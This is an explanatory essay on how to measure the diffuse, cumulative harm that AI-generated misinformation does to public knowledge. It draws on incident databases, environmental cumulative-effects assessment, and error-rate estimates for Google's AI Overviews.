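# How to measure the slow, cumulative harm that AI-generated misinformation does to public knowledge

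## What is diffuse epistemic harm, and why do ordinary methods miss it?

Diffuse epistemic harm is damage to what people know, or to their ability to find out what is true, spread so thinly over a population that no single person suffers a noticeable loss. The subject has become pressing because large language models now answer huge numbers of factual questions from the public, and some share of the answers is slightly wrong. People get these answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Some people also use the models to deliberately flood websites and social media with false text. Whether either the errors or the deliberate falsehoods leave a society knowing less is an open question. The harm is also hard to measure, because the usual ways of registering harm (complaints, lawsuits and incident reports) all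 depend on somebody noticing it.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI failures. Its *Google AI Overviews* page lists a hunter in Idaho who reportedly received a citation in 2025 for hunting a day early. The hunter had relied on an AI-generated search result that misstated the state's rules. Suppose an AI summary gives the same wrong opening date to everyone who asks. Most of them stay home that day, or go out a week later, and never learn that the date was wrong. Their false belief is an epistemic harm, and it is diffuse because it is spread across many people who each see no consequence from it.

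Harm is cumulative when many small errors add up or interact over time, such as a wrong date, a wrong tax threshold, or a dosage that is right for adults but too high for children. "Diffuse" describes how a harm is distributed among its victims, while "cumulative" describes how it arises from its causes. Harms are often both, but a single patient who reads forty slightly wrong answers about one drug may suffer a cumulative harm that is not diffuse.

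Philosophers worked on this structure long before language models existed. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, borrows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of an accumulative harm, which many people's actions bring about although no single action would suffice. In the standard example, one car's exhaust hurts nobody, but the exhaust of many cars can reach an unhealthy level. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, describes the same gap between one act and millions of repetitions, and calls the single act "almost or perhaps entirely" harmless. Whether a single act does very little harm or none at all matters for measuring the total. If each small error does a little damage, an analyst can estimate the average and multiply by the number of errors. But if errors do nothing until their total crosses some threshold, multiplication gives the wrong answer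 on both sides of it, and the analyst has to find the threshold.

Epistemic harm also includes damage to people's ability to find out what is true, which can happen even when the answers they get are correct. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates the main damage there. It argues that a finished, fluent answer lets readers skip the work of judging evidence, so they rely on plausibility instead. On this view, the hunter who got the right date from a summary and has stopped opening the state's rulebook is a little less able to find out what is true than before. A count of false statements would miss this harm because the date was correct.

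### Careless speech and its neighbours

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses misinformation as the umbrella term for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads on purpose. A hallucination is an AI output that looks plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information, with no intention behind it. In the hunting example, a neighbour who misremembers the opening date spreads misinformation; an opponent of hunting who posts a false date so that hunters get fined spreads disinformation; and a chatbot that invents a season for a protected animal has hallucinated.

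Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, add the concept of careless speech. They define it as text that answers a factual question, that an ordinary user would reasonably take as authoritative, and that has at least one of seven defects. The text may contain a factual error or invention, present only one of several viewpoints, omit context the reader needs, give no sign of uncertainty, cite no source, cite something unrelated to the claim, or summarise a real source wrongly. Several of these defects can occur in text that contains no false sentences. For example, a summary that gives the correct opening date for one hunting zone but omits that other zones open later is careless speech, and it would pass a simple fact-check.

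Their examples include a trivial error, in which ChatGPT gave one of them the wrong place of birth, and a serious one, in which Bing's chatbot gave a political scandal as the reason for an indictment of Boris Johnson that never happened. They argue that small, quiet errors are the greater danger. Developers can train models to avoid the most blatant falsehoods, such as Holocaust denial. Readers can catch others unaided, such as the Google answer in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 693* that recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. Both miss subtle inaccuracies because only an expert would spot them. Models also state these errors as confidently as everything else, and people tend to remember the times a model was right. Uncorrected errors can then be repeated and may end up in the text used to train later models.

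This is a good argument about detection, but it does not quite establish the ranking. The harm from any class of error depends on how often it occurs, how often it escapes notice, and how much it matters when it does. Subtle errors are plausibly more common and more often missed, but less serious, since a wrong birthplace rarely hurts anyone. Wachter and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities, and they say that the evidence linking a confident tone to belief needs more research. Their examples date from 2023 and early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. That may well help their case, because if obvious errors like the glue example disappear first, the errors that remain will be mostly subtle, though there will be fewer of them.

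They call the immediate harm of careless speech the harm of being misinformed, which happens when a person reads it and forms an inaccurate belief. Careless speech also does a slower, collective harm by eroding shared knowledge and rigorous ways of testing claims. They write that the long-term harms "resist easy quantification, measurement and mitigation" and that a full accounting was impossible at the time. Measurement is also hard because, as they accept, reasonable observers can disagree about whether a given output qualifies as careless speech. Two raters will usually agree that a date is wrong, but they may disagree about whether an account of a philosophical debate leans too heavily on one school.

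### Why individual complaints fail

Legal systems mostly learn about harm from the people who suffer it. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains why this works badly for AI, starting by separating three kinds of harm. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across the members of a group. Societal harm damages an interest that society as a whole holds, over and above the sum of its members' interests. In Smuha's example, a biased facial recognition system wrongs the people it misidentifies and people of colour as a group. It also damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including the interest of people the system never scans.

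Smuha's article predates ChatGPT, and its examples concern equality, democracy and the rule of law, but its scheme applies fairly easily to knowledge. The fined hunter suffers an individual harm, and all the readers who believe the wrong date suffer a collective one. If people can no longer assume that a published date is right, or no longer agree on where to look it up, the harm is societal and reaches even those who have never used an AI system. The distinction matters for measurement as well as for law. A collective harm can in principle be added up person by person, while a societal harm needs its own indicator, just as a survey of trust in institutions measures something different from a count of individual complaints.

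Three obstacles stand between an individual harm and a complaint, and Smuha names each of them:

- **The knowledge gap problem.** People often do not know that a system has harmed them, and those who suspect it struggle to prove the cause. A reader with a false belief is an extreme case, because somebody who knew the belief was false would no longer hold it.
- **The threshold problem.** Even a person who does notice may find the harm too small to justify the cost of a challenge. Nobody hires a lawyer over a date they never acted on.
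- **The egocentrism problem.** People consent to a practice, or put up with it, because they gain something from it. A quick answer is convenient, and the user who accepts an occasional error in return has no reason to think about what the same bargain does to everybody else.

The Idaho hunter's case overcame the first two obstacles and came to light because a citation revealed the error and made it expensive. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear long after the practice that caused it and to come from the combined conduct of many organisations, so even a determined complainant would have trouble naming a defendant. Smuha takes remedies from environmental law, where regulators faced the same difficulty earlier.

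### Why counting incidents fails

Incident databases seem able to capture harms that victims don't notice, since a journalist or researcher can report them instead. The largest, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has over 17,000 incidents, and the AI Incident Database has over 1,600, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

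According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify each group as describing actual harm (an incident), possible harm (a hazard) or neither, write a title and summary, and merge the group with similar ones already on file. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The monitor therefore counts something close to news stories.

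Counting news stories works tolerably well for plane crashes or wrongful arrests, but a story has no fixed meaning as a unit when the harm is a continuous flow of small errors. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* is a single entry covering every wrong answer in a stream estimated in its summary at millions a day. The OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026) is also one entry, but it combines a death in Florida with the same stream of errors, this time estimated at millions an hour. Bad medical advice from the same product has a separate entry, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). The AI Incident Database gives a full incident number to a single mistake, an AI Overview that misidentified a Boeing aircraft as an Airbus. Adding these records together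 therefore gives one wrong word the same weight as several million wrong answers.

The OECD's definition of an incident can include diffuse harm, since it allows for a "series of events" and for harm to communities. Other collections are stricter. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event, one of which also requires it to be sudden. They warn that these databases are unlikely to capture harms without a single precipitating event. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents and hallucination to 56, but these counts don't show that deliberate abuse does more damage than careless error, because a deepfake of a politician is more likely to make the news than a wrong date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving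 children, reports that incident data also tend to miss dependency and subtle persuasion.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give the most precise account of what goes wrong. A raw count mixes at least three quantities, which in simplified form multiply together:

*recorded incidents = share of harms that get reported × exposure × harm per exposure*

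Exposure usually means one person seeing one piece of content once, but Mengesha and colleagues use the word for any opportunity for harm. The number of reported incidents may rise because journalists look harder for them, because more people use the product, or because the product has become more dangerous, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Their worked case concerns conversations in which American users raise suicide or self-harm and the chatbot responds badly. The AI Incident Database held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The researchers also made an independent estimate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. They estimated about 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and about 4 million in 12 million in 2025. The total rose even though the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent.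 These numbers are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the team rates its confidence as medium. Still, the database recorded only twelve of something like 4 million bad responses in 2025, and readers could not tell from its rising incident count that chatbots had become safer per conversation.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that studying harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report requires surveys and data from the companies. Social media posts can partly supplement these sources, but like complaints, they only cover harms that someone has noticed. Rowe and colleagues filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about AI harms and found kinds of harm that expert lists had overlooked.

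### From errors to effects: four links

If victims and reporters cannot provide a total for the harm, researchers have to estimate it by starting with the errors and tracing their effects through four linked steps.

| Link | What researchers can observe | What they must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors produced | Wrong statements in a sample of AI answers | The error rate over all answers, including topics that nobody sampled |
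| Errors seen | Usage and page-view counts, where companies release them | Whether people read the wrong sentence, and what they would have read instead |
| Beliefs changed | What participants in an experiment believe before and after reading | Whether the change lasts, and whether it happens outside the experiment |
| Effects on a population | Trends in surveys, test results or public behaviour | How much of a trend AI caused |

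There is less evidence for the later links in the chain. Anyone with a list of questions and a reliable answer key can test the first link, but testing the last requires guessing what would have happened without the AI system. Shao's essay makes a similar division between the supply of hallucinations and the demand side, where individuals, groups and institutions respond to them. Shao also notes that the two sides overlap, because vague questions from users produce more errors. The links are therefore not fully independent, and the chain can loop back when someone publishes a false belief on a web page that a later model learns from.

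A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly uncertainty grows between a wrong answer and a bad decision. If people read one in five of a million wrong answers, one reading in ten changes a belief, and one changed belief in a hundred leads to a bad decision, the result is 200 bad decisions. If each of the three fractions is wrong by a factor of three, all in the same direction, the result falls to about 7 or rises to 5,400. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, and this one spans a factor of more than seven hundred.

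### The possibility that the total is small

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that no single AI deployment undermines shared knowledge, but that together they gradually destabilise it. It lists plausible mechanisms: convincing impersonation, the displacement of human experts, and content tailored so closely to each reader that common ground shrinks. But listing mechanisms does not show how large their effects are, and there are serious reasons to think the combined effect could be small.

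The calculation above gives sceptics one reason to doubt that the harm is large. Most of a million errors may go unread, disbelieved or forgotten, and multiplying the small fractions that are read, believed and remembered gives a very small fraction. Scattered errors can also offset each other, as when half the readers think the season opens a day early and half think it opens a day late. But one popular system can give everybody the same wrong date, and identical errors do not cancel, so sceptics should not rely too heavily on this second point.

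Apparent damage may also result from where researchers look. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal of the claim that AI erodes knowledge, discusses activity on Stack Overflow, the main public site for programming questions. Fewer posts there could mean that programmers share less knowledge, or that they now get the same questions answered where researchers cannot see. The paper treats distinguishing erosion from displacement as the central empirical problem, and argues that no single platform's figures can solve it. It also cites field studies that found substantial productivity gains from AI at work, which should be weighed against any harm.

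The most important consideration is what would have happened without the AI system. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study behind the headline did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better. Web pages and neighbours can be wrong too. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask for net harm, which is the damage AI does minus the damage it prevents by displacing something worse, and which could be negative. An AI Overview leaves the hunter better informed if it replaces a careless forum post, but probably worse informed if it replaces the state's own rulebook, even when the summary's error rate is the same in both cases.

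## How do environmental regulators assess harm made up of many small contributions?

Since the 1970s, environmental regulators have dealt with harm that no single contributor causes, such as the loss of a wetland one building plot at a time. Their method, cumulative effects assessment, starts with the thing that may be harmed and identifies everything that puts pressure on it. An ordinary environmental impact assessment instead starts with one proposed project and identifies what it might damage.

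The method took shape in the United States under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued regulations for applying the act. They defined a cumulative effect as the environmental effect of an action combined with those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, regardless of who takes them. Agencies then spent years in litigation over what this required. The courts upheld the duty to assess cumulative effects but gave little guidance on how to do it. The council's non-binding handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), filled some of the gap. It illustrates the difficulty with a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta, where decisions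 by more than 400 agencies may have an effect.

### The eleven steps

Practitioners use the term "valued component" for something they want to protect, such as a fish population, the air over a city or a historic neighbourhood. A stressor is any activity or substance that puts pressure on it. The eleven steps are easiest to follow with one of the handbook's examples in mind, a proposed power plant upstream of a trout spawning ground.

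1. Identify the cumulative effects that matter and set the goals of the study. Here the analyst picks the trout as a valued component and drops issues that have no bearing on the decision.
2. Set the boundaries in space. These follow the stretch of river the trout use, since fish do not keep to county lines.
3. Set the period. If the plant's own effects last five years, five years may be enough, but the period has to be longer if those effects would combine with those of later projects.
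4. List the other contributors. An existing mine and a planned logging operation both affect the spawning ground, so they go on the list. A nearby farm stays off it, because the farm's sediment enters the river further downstream.
5. Describe how the trout respond to change and how much stress they can withstand.
6. Describe the stresses already acting on them and compare these with regulatory limits.
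7. Fix a baseline, the state of affairs against which to judge later change. It should include how the trout have fared in the past and how they would probably fare without the plant.
8. Trace causes to effects, for instance from logging to fine sediment in the stream bed, and from sediment to the number of young fish that emerge.
9. Estimate the size of the combined effect and judge whether it is significant.
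10. Change the project, or add alternatives to it, so as to avoid or reduce the damage.
11. Monitor what actually happens and adjust.

Judging significance is much easier when there is a threshold, a level of stress beyond which the valued component deteriorates. For air pollution, national standards set legal maximum concentrations. Analysts model emissions from existing sources up to 50 kilometres away, and from permitted sources that have not started operating, to see whether one more source would push the total over the limit. There is seldom a known threshold for a trout stream or a neighbourhood, so analysts look at how much has already been lost and guess how close the threshold is. The Council suggests, for example, that a watershed that has lost half its historical wetlands may cope much worse with floods if it loses more. If analysts can't estimate a threshold, they compare the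 total effect with official goals for the region, and the verdict depends heavily on professional judgement.

The handbook includes a sample table for adding up effects, with columns for past, present, proposed and future actions. In the row for fish, past actions have destroyed half of the 1950 population. The proposed project would increase the remaining fish by 5 percent while other actions remove a few percent, leaving the population 48 percent below its 1950 level. A reader who looked only at the project's column would see the increase and miss the much larger earlier loss.

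The total in the wetlands row is wrong because it mixes percentages of the original wetlands with percentages of the *existing* wetlands. Past actions have destroyed 78 percent of the original wetlands, and the other columns list further losses of 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the existing wetlands, two of them repeated every year for several years. Compounding those losses brings the total to about 82 percent of the original area, but the table gives 95 percent. The figures are only illustrative, but when an official example contains this mistake, less careful assessments probably do too.

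### When effects do not simply add up

Suppose one project would kill 25 percent of a trout population and another would kill 10 percent. If the effects are additive, the two together kill 35 percent. Adding the percentages is a simplification, because if the second project kills 10 percent of the fish that survive the first, the total is 32.5 percent.

Effects are synergistic when their total is greater than the sum of the separate effects. The Council's example is hydropower turbines, which kill some fish and stun others, attracting predators that eat the stunned ones. Nutrients and warm water discharged into the same river can also together cause an algal bloom that uses up more oxygen than the two would separately. The Council calls effects countervailing when they partly cancel each other out.

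When harm has a threshold, the same tonne of sediment may have no effect in a clean river but kill the remaining trout in a dirty one. To work out the effect of one contributor, an analyst therefore has to know what all the others were adding.

Toxicologists have a simple additive method for mixtures of chemicals, the hazard index. For each chemical they divide a person's exposure by a reference level, which is a dose that regulators expect to cause no appreciable harm over a lifetime. They then add up the ratios:

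*hazard index = exposure₁ / reference₁ + exposure₂ / reference₂ + … + exposureₙ / referenceₙ*

If drinking water contains three solvents, each at 40 percent of its reference level, every solvent passes when tested alone. The hazard index adds the three fractions to get 1.2, and regulators treat a value above 1 as a signal to investigate further. Adding them assumes that the chemicals damage the body in the same way, so that a dose of one can stand in for a dose of another. The index overstates the danger if one solvent damages the liver and another the lungs, and understates it if the solvents amplify each other's effects. An index of 2 does not mean twice as much illness as an index of 1. The method is useful for screening because it identifies harmful combinations that chemical-by-chemical limits miss.

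### An index for the whole ocean

Trout and solvents are fairly tractable because there is one victim and a short list of causes. Halpern and colleagues (2008), in *A Global Map of Human Impact on Marine Ecosystems*, attempted something far more ambitious. They divided the ocean into squares of one square kilometre and gave each a score for the combined impact of 17 stressors, among them fishing, shipping, pollution and warming, on 20 types of ecosystem. The score for a square is

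*I = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ*

Here *D* is the intensity of stressor *i* in that square, on a scale from 0 to 1. *E* is 1 if ecosystem *j* is present and 0 if not. The weight *μ* measures how vulnerable ecosystem *j* is to stressor *i*, on a scale from 0 to 4. The formula multiplies these three numbers for every pairing of stressor and ecosystem, then adds the results.

Intensities are measured in different units, such as tonnes of fertiliser and numbers of ships, so the team took the logarithm of each and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Suppose 10, 100 and 1,000 ships a year pass through three squares. The base-10 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, and dividing by the largest gives intensities of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Taking logarithms stops a few very busy squares from making everywhere else look untouched, but it also treats an increase from 10 ships to 100 as equal to an increase from 100 to 1,000. That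 is reasonable if each extra ship does less harm than the one before, but wrong if the ecosystem collapses at 900 ships.

The weights come from expert judgement. Pairing 17 stressors with 20 ecosystems gives 340 weights, far too many to establish by experiment, so the team used a standardised procedure to turn specialists' views on each pairing into a number.

A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. One square contains seagrass and mud, and suffers from both fertiliser run-off and shipping.

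| Stressor | Intensity | Weight for seagrass | Weight for mud | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser run-off | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 |
| Shipping | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Total | | | | 3.95 |

Banning ships would lower the score to 3.2, while halving the intensity of run-off would lower it to 2.35. The index is useful for such comparisons, but it can count the destruction of a habitat as a large improvement. If the run-off killed all the seagrass, *E* for seagrass would drop to 0 on the next map, every seagrass term would disappear, and the score would fall to 1.05. The 2008 team acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that past overfishing and habitat destruction do lasting damage that a map of current stressors leaves out.

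They checked the scores against independent estimates of ecological condition in 16 regions containing coral reefs, and the scores accounted for 63 percent of the variation. That is respectable for such a crude formula, though 16 regions is a small sample. They then used the same comparison to decide which scores count as low or high impact everywhere else. Their main result, that human activity strongly affects 41 percent of the ocean, therefore depends on applying a scale calibrated in reef regions to the open sea. Adding up the stressors without the expert weights gave a global picture that closely matched the weighted one (R² = 0.83), although local patterns differed.

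In *Recent pace of change in human impact on the world's ocean* (2019), Halpern, Frazier and colleagues repeated the exercise for every year from 2003 to 2013, with 14 stressors and 21 ecosystems. They rescaled each stressor against a known or estimated ecological threshold where one existed, and otherwise against a high value in the worldwide data. They also averaged over the habitats in a square instead of summing, so a square no longer scores higher just for containing more habitats. With averaging, the invented square above would score 1.98 instead of 3.95.

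Over those eleven years, impact rose significantly across 59 percent of the ocean and fell significantly in 5 percent, and the median score rose from 0.59 to 1.0. Episodes of unusually warm water accounted for about three quarters of the global increase. When the researchers removed sea temperature from the calculation, the area with a significant increase grew to 77 percent, although the increases were much smaller. Sea temperature, a strong and variable stressor, had obscured a slow, widespread rise in the others. The trend is more reliable than any single year's map because any errors in the weights are the same every year.

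The method's main weakness is still that it adds stressors together. The researchers write that stressors often amplify one another and that ecosystems probably respond nonlinearly, with harm accelerating as stress grows, but that too few thresholds are known to put this into the formula. They therefore expect their scores to be too low. The 2008 team also worried that adding everything up might exaggerate impacts near the coast, but found little sign of this when they averaged instead. The score has no unit, and 2.0 does not mean twice as much damage as 1.0. A similar index for false information would have the same problems.

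### Dividing up a permitted total

An index can show where the pressure is greatest, but it does not determine how much each contributor may add. A pollution budget does. Under the US Clean Water Act, officials calculate a total maximum daily load, which is the most of a given pollutant that a lake or river can receive while still meeting its water quality standard. They then divide it up:

*total load = shares for pipes + shares for diffuse sources and natural background + margin of safety*

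Say a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. Officials might allot 40 kilograms to a sewage works and a factory, allow 50 for farms, streets and natural run-off, and hold back 10 in case their model is wrong. If a second factory wants to discharge 5 kilograms, another source has to cut back by 5 or officials have to refuse. This holds even if 5 kilograms would be harmless on its own, because the limit applies to the lake as a whole.

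Nelson (2025), in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, describes the same idea in laws that cap the total volume of water people may take from a river. It also appears in climate law, where Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned that using up the carbon dioxide budget now would leave future generations a heavier burden.

Setting a budget requires more knowledge than compiling an index. Regulators need a measurable pollutant, an agreed standard, and a model connecting the two. They must also be able to find the sources. An inspector can meter a factory's pipe, but phosphorus from farmland washes off thousands of fields whenever it rains. Federal discharge permits mostly cover pipes, so the farms' share of the budget is often an estimate that no permit enforces.

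### How well it has worked

Early American reviews handled cumulative effects poorly. The Council's handbook describes a sample of 89 environmental assessments, the shorter kind of federal review, from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. At the time, agencies prepared about 45,000 of these assessments in a typical year, compared with 450 full impact statements. Agencies use the short assessment to decide whether a project's effects are significant enough to require a full statement, so a project whose own effect is small normally doesn't get one.

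If twenty projects each remove 2 percent of the remaining marsh, every assessor can truthfully call the loss minor, but together the projects destroy a third of the marsh. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) cites court rulings that even a small addition to an already degraded environment should count as significant. In South Africa, judges found that officials had wrongly ignored what a "proliferation of filling stations" would do to an aquifer.

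But regulators never assess many of the activities that contribute to cumulative harm. Nelson points out that many environmental threats are the wrong size or type to trigger an assessment, and that assessments examine new developments while existing activities continue as before. Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 of them, but they warn that these provisions are unlikely to achieve much without better implementation.

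The twenty marsh assessors' second mistake was to measure the loss against the marsh as they found it. Fisheries scientists call this a shifting baseline. Each generation takes the depleted state it first encounters as normal, so a long decline looks like a series of small dips. A fixed reference date corrects the calculation, but somebody has to choose the date. Nelson and Shirley observe that choosing between conditions before colonisation and conditions just before the project is a value judgement about what sort of environment people want. The choice also largely determines the result, since almost any further loss looks serious against the older baseline and almost none does against the newer one.

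Old records can show the decline. Researchers compared maps of the Jemez Mountains in New Mexico and found that the total length of roads there had grown twelvefold between 1935 and 1981, which nobody assessing a single road would have noticed. However, whether such records exist is a matter of luck. Analysts can sometimes reconstruct past conditions from lake sediment or aerial photographs, but they can rarely recover data that nobody collected at the time.

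Gaps in the data also push the totals down, because a stressor that nobody has measured contributes zero. The 2008 ocean map left out recreational fishing, fish farming and illegal catches, and the 2019 update left out plastic and noise. The problem also extends beyond oceans. A review of 90 methods, cited by the Council, found that none of the 12 most promising met all the criteria for a cumulative analysis, and that most were good at describing the problem but poor at quantifying it. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* advises that when the data will not support a prediction, it is still worth establishing whether things are getting better or worse. The Council describes the goal as a better decision rather than a perfect analysis, and does not accept missing research as a reason to skip the exercise.

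An agency that analyzes cumulative harm well may still be unable to act on its findings, because it seldom controls the other projects that contribute. Planners of a highway through Pennsylvania's Lackawanna Valley expected it to attract housing and industry that they had no power to regulate. So they sponsored a land-use plan for the whole valley and model rules that its municipalities could adopt. This required cooperation between federal, state and county bodies, which is hard to arrange for every road.

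### American law since 2025

The legal duty to analyse cumulative impacts has become much weaker in the United States, which invented this kind of analysis. Changes made in 2020 removed the definition of cumulative impacts, and a 2022 rule restored it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2025, following an executive order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality issued an interim rule withdrawing all of its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. The Council reasoned that its power to bind other agencies had come from a 1977 order by President Carter, which Trump had revoked.

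The act still requires agencies to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of what they propose. In a February memo, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, the Council's chief of staff noted that the act never uses the term "cumulative effects", but told agencies to consider foreseeable effects whether or not anyone would call them cumulative (Scarlett, 2025). On that reading, mostly the terminology changed.

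That May, the Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that the act does not require agencies to analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and it told lower courts to defer to agencies about where to draw the line. In September 2025 Scarlett, by then the Council's chairman, replaced the February memo with another of the same title that reflects the ruling. An agency may still examine other projects if this would help it decide, but it should explain why it did so and where it stopped. Under the act, agencies can now largely choose whether to consider the other contributors.

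Several agencies have chosen to review cumulative effects less. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the Department of the Interior dropped its requirement for cumulative impact analysis, along with more than 80 percent of its regulations under the act. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cut back its cumulative reviews, and its head cited the Supreme Court's decision, as Anchondo and Farah (2026) report in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*. The commission licenses hydropower dams, and the handbook's standard examples of a cumulative effect included several dams blocking fish in one river basin. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, judges that the past three years have "dramatically weakened" the act and adds that advocates of faster permits want to weaken it further.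 Pollution budgets for lakes and rivers rest on a separate statute, the Clean Water Act, so withdrawing the Council's regulations does not repeal them.

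## How many false statements do AI answers put in front of people?

To assess a polluted river, an analyst first finds out how much of the pollutant flows in. The matching quantity for AI answers is the number of false statements that people see. The usual estimate multiplies an error rate by the number of exposures. Google's AI Overviews suit this method because anyone can run a search and record what appears. For overviews the sum is

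*wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong*

The best-known result comes from a New York Times article of April 2026, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The reporters wrote that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and that about 9 percent of overviews were wrong, which they said amounted to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million, but this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview.

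Many Google searches don't produce an AI overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a total of up to 225 billion false overviews a year, based on half of all searches producing an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found an overview on only 13.7 percent of the searches they ran.

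| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour, at 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 571 million | 51 million |
| Half | 285 million | 26 million |
| 13.7 percent | 78 million | 7 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, even if the error rate is taken as given. They also imply that the errors are spread very thinly across many people. Google says that overviews reach more than 2 billion people. For that many users, the lowest estimate comes to two or three wrong overviews per person per month, and the highest to about nineteen.

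All three rows count each search as an exposure, which overstates exposure. Some people scroll past the overview to the links, and Google hides the end of long overviews behind a "Show more" button that many readers presumably never press.

### The error rate

The 9 percent comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested overviews at the newspaper's request. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions and answers. According to the newspaper, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google was using its Gemini 2 model, and repeated them in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The overviews were right 85 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second. One error was giving 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

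The usable sample was much smaller than 4,326. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the team assessed only 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3 because it dropped every query for which it could not find the exact passages the overview cited. Only 158 queries allowed a direct comparison of the two models. On those, accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent, a difference of about eight answers, which chance could produce. Overviews probably did improve, but some of the six-point headline gain may come from a different mix of questions in each round.

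Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions are unlike what people type. The second objection is stronger because, according to The Decoder, SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, which makes it harder by design than ordinary searching. The true error rate for everyday searches could therefore be well below 9 percent.

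Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. Three points would be a third of the whole error rate, though Webb treats the gap as small.

The grading also biases the count of false statements downward, because the grading model, GPT-5, checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly. An overview that gave the right year for the museum but named the wrong founder would have counted as correct.

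### The share of searches with an overview

For 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them in a browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches they ran, 7,583 (13.7 percent) returned an overview.

Trending searches are an unusual sample. Just over half of these concerned sport, where overviews appeared 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for health and 46.1 percent for hobbies and leisure. Phrasing made a larger difference. Searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "is" produced an overview 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for other searches. Questions made up less than 8 percent of the sample. If questions make up a fifth of ordinary searches, the same rates would put overviews on about 21 percent of searches and raise the hourly estimate from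 7 million wrong answers to about 10.5 million.

Multiplying these two averages also hides an assumption, because the error rate comes from trivia questions and the appearance rate from trending searches. A sounder estimate would work through each kind of search separately and then add up the results:

*wrong answers = Σₖ searchesₖ × share with an overviewₖ × share wrongₖ*

Here *k* stands for a kind of search, such as medical questions or football scores. If overviews appear mostly where they are reliable, as Google says it intends, multiplying the averages overestimates the total. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between how often overviews appear in a topic and how well their sources support them, but with only 19 topics, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

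### Claims instead of answers

Oumi's headline figure counts answers, while Xu and colleagues counted atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked as true or false on their own. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and to compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

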